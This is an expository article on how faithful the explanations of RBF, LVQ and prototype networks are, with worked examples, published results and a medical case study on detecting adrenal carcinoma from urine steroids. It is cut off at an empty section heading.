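# Neurons that stand for regions: how faithful the explanations of RBF, LVQ and prototype networks are, and what carries over to language models

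## Local units and what their explanations claim

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small functions called units or neurons. In most networks, a single unit responds to a very wide range of inputs, and it is hard to say what any one unit stands for. A local unit has a point called its centre and responds strongly only to inputs near that point. Radial basis function (RBF) networks consist of local units, while learning vector quantization (LVQ) and the newer prototype networks also compare an input with stored points. These networks offer simple explanations, such as that the network classified a bird as a woodpecker because part of the photograph is close to a stored example of a woodpecker's head. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) reports that researchers have tried prototype networks on X-rays,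 MRI scans and mammograms. A doctor who reads such an explanation needs to know whether it matches what the network did.

A unit takes a vector (a list of numbers) and returns one number. Units that work side by side form a layer, and their outputs make up the vector that the next layer receives. The raw input, such as the pixel values of a photograph or a row of laboratory measurements, is a point in the input space. The vectors that the inner layers compute are points in a latent space, whose coordinates usually have no assigned meaning. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds one vector per token, called the hidden state. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes this vector as a summary of the token together with its context. Finally, the model computes a score,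 or logit, for every possible next token by multiplying the hidden state by a vector of weights for that token. An image classifier computes a logit for each class in the same way. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

### Half-spaces and neighbourhoods

The most common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), multiplies each coordinate of its input by a weight, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. With weights (2,1), its response to a point (x,y) is 2x + y wherever that sum is positive. By contrast, a local unit with its centre at (2,1) and a width of 1 has the response exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance from the input to the centre.

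| Input | Distance from (2,1) | Local unit | ReLU unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2,1) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (2,2) | 1 | 0.61 | 6 |
| (10,10) | 12.04 | almost 0 | 30 |

The ReLU unit responds six times as strongly to the distant point as to (2,1), because its output measures how far an input lies in one direction and has no peak. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses the term receptive field for the region where a unit's output is above zero. For the ReLU unit, that region is a half-space, everything on one side of the line 2x + y = 0. Adding a constant to the sum shifts the line but keeps it straight. The local unit's output never quite reaches zero, so its region needs a cut-off. With a cut-off of one half, the region contains every input within 1.18 of the centre. A high output from the local unit therefore means that the input is close to (2,1), but a high output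 from the ReLU unit does not.

Each ReLU unit is active on a half-space, and many half-spaces can intersect in a bounded region. The units then represent that region jointly, and no single unit stands for it.

The contrast matters most for inputs unlike anything in the training data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number makes a ReLU classifier's probability for some class approach 1. They also proved that far from every centre, an RBF classifier gives each of K classes a probability of about 1/K, because all the local units output almost zero and so the logits are all close to zero. Their formula can be used to calculate the distance required. For example, with ten classes, units of width 1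 and output weights whose differences between any two classes sum to at most 20, every class has a probability between 9% and 11% at a distance of 3.3 from the nearest centre.

The result about ReLU networks does not carry over directly to photographs, because pixel values are bounded. The guarantee for RBF classifiers applies to distance in the space the local units occupy, so if a deep network computes that space, a strange photograph can still be mapped close to a centre.

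### From regions to concepts

A network is transparent at the level of concepts only if each unit corresponds to something a person can name and the decision follows from those units. A unit does not meet the first condition just by responding to a neighbourhood. These conditions are close to what Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. His example is a decision tree in which one node reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". He also warned that some parameters only seem intuitive. For example, the weight that links vaccination to the risk of flu can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also receives facts such as old age.

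Ordinary units often can't be named after a single concept. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that early investigators found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But researchers had discussed concepts spread across many units as early as 1986, and a neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity. According to Hindupur and colleagues, a unit specialises in one concept only if its receptive field matches the region that the concept occupies. A half-space suits a concept that a flat boundary can separate from all others. By the same reasoning, a ball around a centre suits a compact cluster but fits a long or ring-shaped one badly, so local units also depend on an assumption about how the data are distributed.

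The other requirement, that the decision follow from the named units, does not depend on the units being local. Madsen and colleagues built a language model, Steerling-8B, in which each logit splits exactly into contributions from separate concepts, and they assembled a library of over 33,000 concepts for it. Each concept is a direction in the latent space, with no centre. The split is exact because an additional channel carries whatever the named concepts miss, so part of a logit can come from outside the named concepts.

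Small prototype networks without a deep network in front of them come close to meeting both requirements. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) give three reasons in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*: the prototypes lie in the input space, where people can inspect them; the distance comes from a formula people can follow; and the nearest prototype determines the class. If a deep network computes the space where the prototypes lie, nobody can say why two samples are close together, and Saralajew and colleagues would call the model "partially interpretable" at best. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of such models in medical imaging, likewise treats whether a prediction uses prototypes and whether those prototypes are interpretable as separate design choices.

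### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model computed and used. It is plausible if it convinces people, whether or not the model was right or the explanation faithful (Jacovi and Goldberg, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, 2020). In an earlier paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers often conflate the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example was a judge who reads a model's reasons for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

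An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights more and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against using human ratings to test faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

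In a prototype network, the comparison with the prototype is a step in the computation, not an explanation added afterwards. Nauta and Seifert argue, roughly, that this makes the reasoning correct by design and leaves only the picture that stands for the prototype open to doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg are more suspicious. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim until someone verifies it, and they point to attention, the mechanism by which language models weigh some tokens more than others. Researchers had treated attention as inherently interpretable before later studies cast doubt on it.

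Critics and defenders of prototype networks disagree less than they seem to. The network does compute similarity scores and combine them, but users see only a picture, a box and a short list, each of which can misrepresent that computation. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. Since any explanation simplifies, a critic can always find some input on which it fails.

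### Four claims in one sentence

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the image classifier ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That*, whose title became the slogan for this style of explanation. The user sees a test photograph with a box around, say, a bird's head, next to a patch from a training photograph and a similarity score. In one of the paper's examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 against a stored head, and its wing scores 4.392 against a stored wing. The network weights such scores and adds them up for each species. Taken literally, "this looks like that" implies four separate claims, any of which can be false while the others are true.

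The claim of identity is that the displayed example is the vector the network used. A prototype starts as a learned vector that need not match any photograph. Chen and colleagues therefore include a training step called projection, which replaces each prototype with the nearest latent vector from a training image of the same class. Without projection, the displayed example would only be close to the prototype.

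The next claim, about place, is that the marked area caused the match. ProtoPNet scores every position of a coarse grid against the prototype, 7 by 7 for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and enlarges the resulting similarity map to the size of the photograph to find where to draw the box. The claim is false if the high score came largely from pixels outside the box.

Likeness is the claim that inputs the network computes as close also look alike to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) states that two patches look similar to ProtoPNet if and only if they look similar to a human, so the claim can fail in either direction. Unlike the other claims, it can fail even when the report is accurate. Suppose that a network maps a bird's head and a bare branch to the same latent point, (2,2). The local unit with its centre at (2,1) returns 0.61 for both,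 and "distance 1, score 0.61" is true of both. Yet a person who sees only the head beside a stored head will wrongly conclude that the network has recognised a head, because they don't see that the branch gets the same score.

The fourth claim is that the closest prototypes determine the network's decision. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) uses a small invented example to show how this claim can fail. In the example, a network distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins using five prototypes, each with a weight for each species.

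| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, image A | Score, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

In both images the royal beak is the closest prototype, with a score of 8. After multiplying and adding, image A gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as royal. Image B also gets 115 points for royal, but 137 for emperor, so the network classifies it as emperor. An explanation that shows only the top prototype would be "because it has a royal beak" for both images, even though that doesn't match the answer for image B. It would omit the evidence in the scores of 6 and 7.

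### Why a result has to name its test

Researchers can agree on what faithfulness means and still disagree on how to measure it. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight published measures in a common form. All eight are based on the model's score when the input is altered, but they differ in what counts as success. Infidelity, for example, is the error in predicting the change in score from the explanation's importance values. Sufficiency is the drop in score when only the features selected by the explanation are kept, and comprehensiveness is the drop when only those features are removed.

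Three explanations of the same model can contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on-off features that scores 20 when all are on, and compare three explanations of it. Each explanation ranks a different pair of features highest.

| Top pair of features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
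| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure of faithfulness ranks a different explanation method first. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this happens because the demand for faithfulness is incomplete, not because of measurement error. It requires an explanation to be accurate without specifying what the explanation claims. A list of two features, for example, may mean that the prediction depends on them, or that they would be enough to produce it. The right reading depends on the explanation's purpose, such as telling a loan applicant why a bank refused the loan.

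Their analysis covers importance values and selected features, but not prototypes. Prototypes raise much the same difficulty, and calling an explanation "faithful" is not very informative unless the reader knows what it claims and how that claim was tested. Masking the marked patch and measuring the change in the prototype's score tests whether the explanation marks the right place, but not whether that prototype decided the class. Even the test of place can mislead. Nauta and Seifert give the example of a prototype for a car tyre. If one of four tyres is masked, the prototype still finds a match in another, so a correct explanation would appear to fail.

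## Radial basis function networks

Each local unit in a radial basis function (RBF) network has a centre in the raw input space, so a person can compare the centre with an input one measurement at a time. *Multivariable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks* (Broomhead and Lowe, 1988) introduced the design. It describes training as fitting a surface to known data points, and the network's answer for a new input as the height of the surface between those points. A later recollection, *Radial Basis Function Network*, traces the idea to a talk on interpolation by the mathematician Mike Powell, which Broomhead happened to attend.

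### From distances to an output

For an input x, the network measures the distance to each centre, converts each distance into a response, multiplies the responses by output weights and adds the results:

f_k(x) = b_k + Σ_j w_jk φ(‖x − c_j‖), where φ(d) = exp(−d²/(2σ²)) for a Gaussian unit.

Here c_j is the centre of unit j, σ is its width, w_jk is the weight from unit j to output k, and b_k is a constant called the bias. A classifier has one output per class, and all the outputs use the same units. "Radial" means only that the response depends on distance. Broomhead and Lowe also tried responses that grow with distance, such as √(1 + d²). An RBF unit is therefore local only if its response falls off with distance, as the Gaussian does.

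One of their examples is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, in which the output should be 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. No straight line separates the inputs that should give 1 from the others, but two local units with centres at (0,0) and (1,1) can separate them. The table uses the response exp(−d²), a Gaussian with a width of about 0.71, where d is the distance from the input to the unit's centre.

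| Input | Unit at (0,0) | Unit at (1,1) | Sum | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 1 | 0.135 | 1.135 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0.135 | 1 | 1.135 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.736 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.736 | 1 |

Any threshold between 0.736 and 1.135 separates the two groups. Broomhead and Lowe found that the fitted output can still be wrong if the bias is left out. Least squares then gives both units a weight of about 0.40, and the network returns 0.46 where it should return 0 and 0.30 where it should return 1. With a bias of 2.84 and both weights at −2.50, the fit is exact. A person can read that network as "the answer is 1 unless the input is close to (0,0) or (1,1)".

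### Where the centres come from

Broomhead and Lowe chose the centres and widths in advance. The best output weights can then be found by solving linear equations, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution. In the strictest version, every training input becomes a centre and the network fits every data point exactly, including the noise. To avoid fitting the noise, they suggested using fewer centres, either a selection of the training inputs or points spread evenly over the region that contains data. A centre copied from a training input is a real case, so the claim of identity (that the example shown is the vector used) holds automatically, but an evenly spaced centre may be a combination of measurements that no real case has.

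Moody and Darken (1989), in *Fast Learning in Networks of Locally-Tuned Processing Units*, considered fitting all the parameters to labelled examples but chose a hybrid method that needed less computation. An algorithm called k-means first places the centres without using the labels. It assigns each training input to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats. Least squares then sets the output weights. Each centre is therefore an average, which may or may not resemble a real case. The average of two similar flowers is a plausible flower, but if the input codes letters of the alphabet as on-off values, the average of an "a" and an "e" is half of each, which is not a letter.

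Gradient descent can instead move the centres in small steps that reduce the network's errors. Wettschereck and Dietterich tested this in *Improving the Performance of Radial Basis Function Networks by Learning Center Locations* on NETtalk, where a network learns to pronounce each letter of an English word from a window of seven letters. They trained on 1,000 words and tested on another 1,000. With k-means centres, the network got the sound and stress of 57.0% of letters right, not much better than copying the answer from the nearest training example (53.1%). Gradient descent on the centres raised this to 73.8%, above the 70.6% of a conventional network.

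The more accurate centres were harder to interpret, although Wettschereck and Dietterich list being able to read centres as prototypes among the attractions of RBF networks. After gradient descent, the centres differed from one another mainly in their values for the middle letter, the one to pronounce, and had similar values for the outer letters. Ordinary distance counts every input equally, and training moved the centres to compensate, so they encoded which inputs matter as well as what a typical input looks like. A person who reads a centre as a typical stretch of text will therefore misread the outer letters. Training started from real examples, but nothing in it kept the centres close to them.

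### Reading units as rules

In the 1990s, researchers tried to read RBF networks as lists of if-then rules. *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems* (Jang and Sun, 1993) showed that, under certain conditions, an RBF network and a fuzzy inference system compute the same function. A fuzzy inference system contains rules such as "if the temperature is hot and the air is dry, then the output is 5". A membership function gives the degree, between 0 and 1, to which a temperature counts as hot. The system multiplies the degrees for "hot" and "dry" to get the rule's strength, then combines the outputs of all the rules, weighted by strength.

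The equivalence follows from a property of Gaussians. If "hot" and "dry" are Gaussians of the same width, with peaks at c₁ and c₂, their product is

exp(−(x₁ − c₁)²/(2σ²)) × exp(−(x₂ − c₂)²/(2σ²)) = exp(−d²/(2σ²)),

where d is the distance from (x₁,x₂) to (c₁,c₂). The product is therefore a local unit with its centre at the point where both descriptions fit best. Jang and Sun required one unit per rule, a constant output for each rule, Gaussian membership functions of equal width within a rule, and multiplication to combine them. Both models also had to combine the rules in the same way, by a weighted sum or a weighted average.

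Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998) showed in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"* that these conditions are not enough once training changes the network. Their example has two inputs, two fuzzy sets for each input and four rules, so every fuzzy set appears in two rules and the four centres form a rectangle. Training moves each centre separately, so they no longer form a rectangle. "Hot" might then peak at 28 degrees in one rule and at 33 in another. Andersen and colleagues proposed keeping the centres on a grid and giving each unit a separate width for each input.

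Jang replied that the original result concerned only how the output is calculated from the input, and that a designer could give each rule its own membership functions. That preserves the equivalence, but the rules no longer share one definition of "hot". Under either proposal, the equivalence shows only that the rules compute the same function as the network. A trained membership function may no longer match what people mean by "hot".

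Rule extraction starts from a trained network instead of a set of named concepts. In *Knowledge Extraction from Radial Basis Function Networks and Multi-layer Perceptrons*, McGarry, Wermter and MacIntyre turned each unit into one rule by taking an interval around its centre for each input. In *Knowledge Extraction from Local Function Networks*, they tested a refined version on 14 data sets. One rule for identifying irises required a sepal length between 4.17 and 5.83 cm and a petal length between 0.47 and 2.13 cm, among other conditions. They also extracted rules about the units, such as "if units 12, 20, 22, 23 and 32 are active, the class is 4", which show the network's structure but contain no measurements. The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of rule on six of the data sets.

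| Data set | Classes | Network | Interval rules | Unit rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 3 | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| Diabetes | 2 | 76% | 65% | 70% |
| Yeast proteins | 10 | 57% | 26% | 66% |
| E. coli proteins | 8 | 87% | 49% | 72% |
| Sonar | 2 | 95% | 57% | 58% |
| Spoken vowels (Deterding) | 11 | 62% | 9% | 20% |

These percentages compare the rules with the correct answers, not with the network's answers, so they test faithfulness only indirectly. But the rules and the network must disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ. The interval rules therefore disagree with the network in at least 38% of cases on the sonar data and at least 53% on the vowels, where they do no better than guessing among 11 classes. The unit rules for yeast proteins are more accurate than the network, so they may be useful as a classifier, but they differ from the network's answer in at least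 9% of cases.

### Overlapping units and normalised responses

Interval rules are one source of error because they describe a box, while a Gaussian unit responds to a ball. If each interval extends one width either side of the centre, the corners of the box lie √n widths from the centre, where n is the number of inputs, and the unit's response there is exp(−n/2). This is 0.14 for the four measurements of an iris but about 10⁻¹³ for the 60 inputs of the sonar data, so the sonar rule covers inputs that barely activate the unit.

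Overlap between units can also make rules conflict. An iris with sepals 6 cm long and 3 cm wide and petals 4.5 cm long and 1.5 cm wide satisfies both the rule for the species versicolor and one of the rules for virginica. The network resolves the conflict by adding the units' weighted responses, but the rules leave out the weights. McGarry and colleagues found that classes shared up to 35–40% of the units in several networks. They also tried an alternative method, RULEX, whose networks use local units that don't overlap. RULEX could describe most data sets with three to five rules, but its networks failed to learn three of the 14 data sets, including sonar.

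Overlap also changes what an output weight means. Suppose a network has two units on a line, centred at 0 and 1, with no bias, and must output 1 at the first centre and 0 at the second. The weights that achieve this depend on how strongly each unit responds at the other's centre.

| Response at the other centre | Weight of unit at 0 | Weight of unit at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
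| 0.9 | 5.26 | −4.74 |
| 0.99 | 50.25 | −49.75 |

When the units overlap little, each weight is roughly the network's output at that unit's centre, so "near 0, the answer is 1" is a fair reading. When the units are wide, the network produces the same two outputs by subtracting one large number from another, and neither weight describes the output near its own centre. Large weights can also make a distant centre contribute more to the output than the closest one.

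In *A Local Model Network Approach to Nonlinear Modelling* (1994), Murray-Smith recommended fitting each unit separately, with most weight on the data near its centre. In a plain RBF network, each output weight then becomes the average correct output in the unit's neighbourhood, which is easy to interpret. He tested separate fitting on a noisy curve, using networks with a small linear model in place of each output weight. With 101 training points, separate fitting gave a lower error than fitting all the units jointly (0.017 against 0.024). With 1,001 points, joint fitting was more accurate (0.0038 against 0.0059), although its parameters gave little information about the curve near each centre.

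Many designers also normalise the responses, dividing each by their sum so that they add up to 1. Fuzzy systems that take a weighted average of their rules do the same. Murray-Smith showed that a normalised unit can have its peak away from its centre and can become active again far from it. Suppose one unit has its centre at 0 and a width of 2, and another has its centre at 1 and a width of 0.5. The wide unit's normalised response is 0.88 at its own centre and 0.47 at 1, then rises to 0.999 at 3 because the narrow unit's response fades much faster with distance.

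Units of equal width can't reactivate in this way, but normalising them can still remove their locality. With two such units, each unit's normalised response rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the input moves from the other unit's side to its own, and stays near 1 however far the input continues in that direction. Each unit then stands for a half-space, much like the ordinary units that local units were meant to improve on.

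### Low confidence far from every centre

The near-equal probabilities that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs far from every centre depend on responses that fade with distance, so the proof covers only networks without normalisation. It also assumes that there is no bias. With K classes, every probability is then within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest centre satisfies

r² ≥ 2σ² ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)),

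where α is the largest total difference between the output weights of any two classes. In the earlier example, with a width of 1 and α = 20, the required distance was 3.3. Making the weights a hundred times larger increases it only to 4.5, because α appears inside a logarithm. Tripling the width triples the distance to 9.8, so wide units weaken the guarantee much more than large weights do.

A bias can remove the guarantee, because far from every centre the network returns only its biases. The XOR network with a bias returns 2.84 for remote inputs, although its correct outputs are 0 and 1. One network that McGarry and colleagues trained on noisy XOR data has biases of 1.51 and −0.51 for its two classes, so it assigns every remote input to the same class. A softmax of those outputs would give that class a probability of 88%.

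Low confidence is useful if a system can reject a strange input or pass it to a person. But a probability near 1/K can also mean that an ordinary input lies midway between classes. An input far from every centre produces responses close to zero in all the local units, while an ambiguous input activates units for more than one class. A rejection rule should therefore check the responses as well as the final probabilities. Murray-Smith describes earlier networks that warned users about inputs outside the training data, and notes that normalisation makes such warnings harder to produce.

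Saralajew and colleagues use Hein and colleagues' result to explain why several deep prototype networks detect unfamiliar inputs well. They cite experiments by van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020), who placed RBF units after a deep network, chose the class of the closest centre and used the result to estimate uncertainty. The explanation is incomplete, because PIPNet, a prototype network that doesn't use an RBF similarity, also detects unfamiliar inputs well.

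Networks without local units can also become less confident far from their training data. Hein and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers to give every class equal probability on noise images, which also lowered their confidence on unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed extra class prevents arbitrarily high confidence in any network, and *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proposes accounting for some of the uncertainty about a network's weights. A system with local units can also give a reason for rejecting an input, by showing the user the nearest centre and its distance from the input.

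## Learning vector quantization

Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1986, keeps labelled prototypes in the input space, one or more for each class, and gives a new input the label of the nearest one. It has no output weights, so a distant prototype cannot outweigh the nearest one the way a distant centre with a large output weight can in an RBF network.

### How training moves the prototypes

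The first version of the method, LVQ1, takes one training input at a time and finds the nearest prototype. If the two have the same label, the prototype moves a small fraction of the way towards the input. If not, it moves the same amount in the opposite direction:

w ← w + a(x − w) if the labels agree, and w ← w − a(x − w) if they differ.

Suppose the nearest prototype is (1,1), the input is (3,1) and the rate a is 0.1. The input minus the prototype is (2,0), so the prototype moves to (1.2,1) if the labels agree and to (0.8,1) if they don't. The other prototypes don't move.

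A later version, LVQ2.1, moves the nearest prototype with the right label towards the input and the nearest one with a wrong label away from it, but only when the input lies close to the boundary between the two. *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization* (Sato and Yamada, 1995) showed that this rule can push prototypes ever further from the data. Each prototype moves by a fixed fraction of its distance from the input, so if the right one is 4 away and the wrong one is 5 away, the wrong one moves 25% further. In one of the paper's experiments, two prototypes kept moving apart for as long as training ran.

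Prototypes can drift this way without changing any of the classifier's answers. On a line, prototypes at 0 and 1 put the boundary between the classes at 0.5, and so do prototypes at −10 and 11. The explanation "the input is closest to this prototype" would still be true, but a person who took −10 as a typical member of its class would be badly wrong.

Sato and Yamada's generalized LVQ derives the movements from a cost function instead. For each training input, let d₊ be the squared distance to the nearest prototype with the right label and d₋ the squared distance to the nearest one with a wrong label. Training minimises the sum over all inputs of f(μ), where

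μ = (d₊ − d₋) / (d₊ + d₋)

and f is an increasing function. The value of μ lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classification is correct. In the example above it is (16 − 25)/(16 + 25), or −0.22. The resulting steps are proportional to d₋(x − w₊) for the pull and d₊(x − w₋) for the push, which gives 25 × 4 = 100 against 16 × 5 = 80. The pull is now the stronger of the two, and the prototypes settle.

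Sato and Yamada tested the method on printed Chinese characters from 500 classes in 13 fonts, with one prototype per class. It misclassified 0.05% of the test characters, compared with 0.11% for LVQ2.1 and 0.23% for a method that used each class's average as its prototype. Rejecting every character with μ at or above −0.02 eliminated the errors and left only 0.08% of the characters unclassified.

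The same threshold would catch inputs unlike any in the training data. With prototypes at 0 and 1, an input at −1,000 has a μ of about −0.001, because its distances to the two prototypes differ by only a tiny fraction. LVQ assigns a class to every input, however remote, but a μ near zero can show that the choice means little.

### A learned distance

Because ordinary distance counts every measurement equally, training distorted the centres in Wettschereck and Dietterich's RBF networks. Matrix relevance LVQ, which Schneider, Biehl and Hammer (2009) presented in *Adaptive relevance matrices in learning vector quantization*, trains the distance along with the prototypes:

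d(x,w) = (x − w)ᵀΛ(x − w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Λᵢⱼ(xᵢ − wᵢ)(xⱼ − wⱼ), with Λ = ΩᵀΩ.

Because Λ = ΩᵀΩ, the method applies a linear map Ω to the data and then takes the ordinary squared distance, which is never negative. Training adjusts Ω to reduce the same loss as before and rescales Ω after each step so that the diagonal entries of Λ add up to 1.

A diagonal entry Λᵢᵢ is the relevance of measurement i, and determines how much a difference in that measurement alone adds to the distance. Relevances are comparable only if all the measurements are on the same scale, so researchers usually express each measurement in standard deviations first. An off-diagonal entry determines how differences in two measurements combine. If it is negative, differences in the same direction partly cancel and differences in opposite directions add extra distance. If it is positive, the reverse holds.

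For example, both diagonal entries could be 0.5 and the off-diagonal entry −0.5. An input that is 1 above the prototype on both measurements is at distance 0, while one that is 1 above on the first and 1 below on the second is at distance 2. The distance depends only on the gap between the two measurements. An earlier version of the method allowed only diagonal entries. Ghosh, Tino and Bunte (2020) point out in *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models* that this version misses measurements that are relevant only in combination.

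### What people can read from a prototype

Two of the four claims, identity and decision, hold by construction. The prototype shown is the vector that the classifier used, and the nearest prototype determines the class, and no weight can change that. The claim about place hardly applies to a row of laboratory measurements, which has no patch to mark.

The prototype itself is harder to interpret, because training places it where it separates the classes, which may not be where a typical case lies. Sato and Yamada chose the function f so that inputs near the boundary gradually came to dominate training. Prototypes also often start as averages, and an average, like a k-means centre, may not match any real case.

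A learned distance can also make a prototype's values misleading. In the update rule from *Matrix Learning in Learning Vector Quantization* (Biehl, Hammer and Schneider, 2006), Λ multiplies each step of a prototype, so the prototype doesn't move in a direction to which Λ gives no weight. In the example with two measurements, the distance depends only on the gap between them. The prototypes (5,2) and (8,5) both have a gap of 3, so they are at the same distance from every input. Someone might conclude from (8,5) that the first measurement is typically 8, but that value doesn't affect the answer by itself.

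The claim of similarity is weaker for the same reason, since the learned distance between two patients can be zero even when their measurements are very different. But people can inspect Λ to work out why.

Describing the model as choosing the "nearest" prototype can also overstate what it does. With two prototypes and a single matrix Λ, the quadratic terms cancel when one squared distance is subtracted from the other, so the boundary is flat. Each prototype then stands for a half-space, as an ordinary unit does, and the classifier could equally be written as a weighted sum of the measurements with a threshold.

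### Detecting adrenal cancer from urine

The main medical use of matrix relevance LVQ has this form. The adrenal glands produce steroid hormones, and scans often reveal tumours in them by chance. Most are benign, but a few are adrenocortical carcinomas, which only early surgery can cure. In *Urine Steroid Metabolomics as a Biomarker Tool for Detecting Malignancy*, Arlt, Biehl and colleagues (2011) measured 32 steroids in the urine of 102 patients with benign tumours and 45 with carcinomas. They expressed each value relative to those of 88 healthy people, then trained the classifier 1,000 times, each time on a random 90% of the patients, and tested it on the rest.

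A companion paper on the machine learning, *Matrix Relevance LVQ in Steroid Metabolomics Based Classification of Adrenal Tumors* (Biehl, Schneider and colleagues, 2012), compared distance measures. In the table, the area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen carcinoma gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign tumour. The last column gives the accuracy at the threshold where the classifier correctly identifies equal shares of carcinomas and benign tumours.

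| Distance | Steroids | Area under the curve | Accuracy in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32 | 0.873 | 82% |
| Diagonal relevances | 32 | 0.928 | 86% |
| Full matrix | 32 | 0.965 | 90% |
| Full matrix | 9 most relevant | 0.960 | 88% |
| Full matrix | 3 most relevant | 0.942 | 87% |

The same three steroids were the most relevant in more than 95% of the runs. The first, THS, is a breakdown product of a substance that the body normally converts into cortisol. Its high level in carcinomas suggested to Arlt and colleagues that the enzyme for this conversion was blocked or missing. The other two, 5-PT and 5-PD, come from precursors of androgens. This fitted a wider pattern in the raw measurements of 85% of the carcinoma patients, whose tumours began to make steroids but didn't finish them. The relevances identified the markers, but the biological explanation came from the measured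 levels and known biochemistry.

The relevances also provided a ranking for choosing which steroids to measure, since a faster laboratory method could handle only about ten at once. Markers 8 and 12 would have been easy to drop because each is a weak indicator of malignancy on its own and had low relevance in the diagonal version, but Biehl and colleagues found that the full matrix gave weight to the pair.

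The carcinoma prototype is harder to interpret as a typical patient, because it represents 45 patients with differing hormone profiles. Routine blood and urine tests showed an excess of glucocorticoids alone in 11 of them, androgens alone in seven, both in 12 and no hormone excess in 12. The review *How to Differentiate Benign from Malignant Adrenocortical Tumors?* (2021) raises a separate concern, that the study included metastatic cancers, which aren't difficult to diagnose in practice. They made up 36 of the 45 carcinomas.

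Bancos, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tested the method on new patients in a much larger study, EURINE-ACT, published as *Urine steroid metabolomics for the differential diagnosis of adrenal incidentalomas*. They trained a classifier on 15 steroids from 139 earlier patients, then applied it to 2,017 people with newly discovered adrenal masses at 14 centres in 11 countries. Of these people, 98 (4.9%) had adrenocortical carcinoma. The researchers calculated a score from each person's distances to the two prototypes and used two thresholds to classify the risk as low, moderate or high.

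| Test result | Carcinomas (of 98) | Other masses (of 1,919) | Share with carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urine test: high risk | 83 | 157 | 34.6% |
| Urine test: moderate risk | 13 | 655 | 1.9% |
| Urine test: low risk | 2 | 1,107 | 0.2% |
| Tumour at least 4 cm wide | 96 | 392 | 19.7% |
| Large tumour, suspicious scan and high-risk urine test | 81 | 25 | 76.4% |

The area under the curve was 0.946, close to the earlier result. The urine test raised fewer false alarms than tumour size but missed more carcinomas, and it worked best when combined with size and a CT scan. Bancos and colleagues had set the high-risk threshold so that more than 65% of the people above it would have carcinoma, but the actual share was 34.6%. One likely reason is that carcinomas made up 29% of the training cases, and a larger share of any test's positive results are false alarms where the disease is rarer.

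The study also applied the classifier to 65 people with other malignant tumours, which neither prototype represented. It rated seven of them as high risk, 28 as moderate and 30 as low. A low-risk result meant that the input was closer to the benign prototype than to the carcinoma prototype, which is true of many cancers that don't produce steroids.

The physicians treating these patients never saw the urine results, so that the results couldn't influence the diagnosis. This made the test of accuracy fair, but it also means the study provides no evidence on whether a prototype or a list of relevances helps a physician decide.

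### Relevances that are not unique

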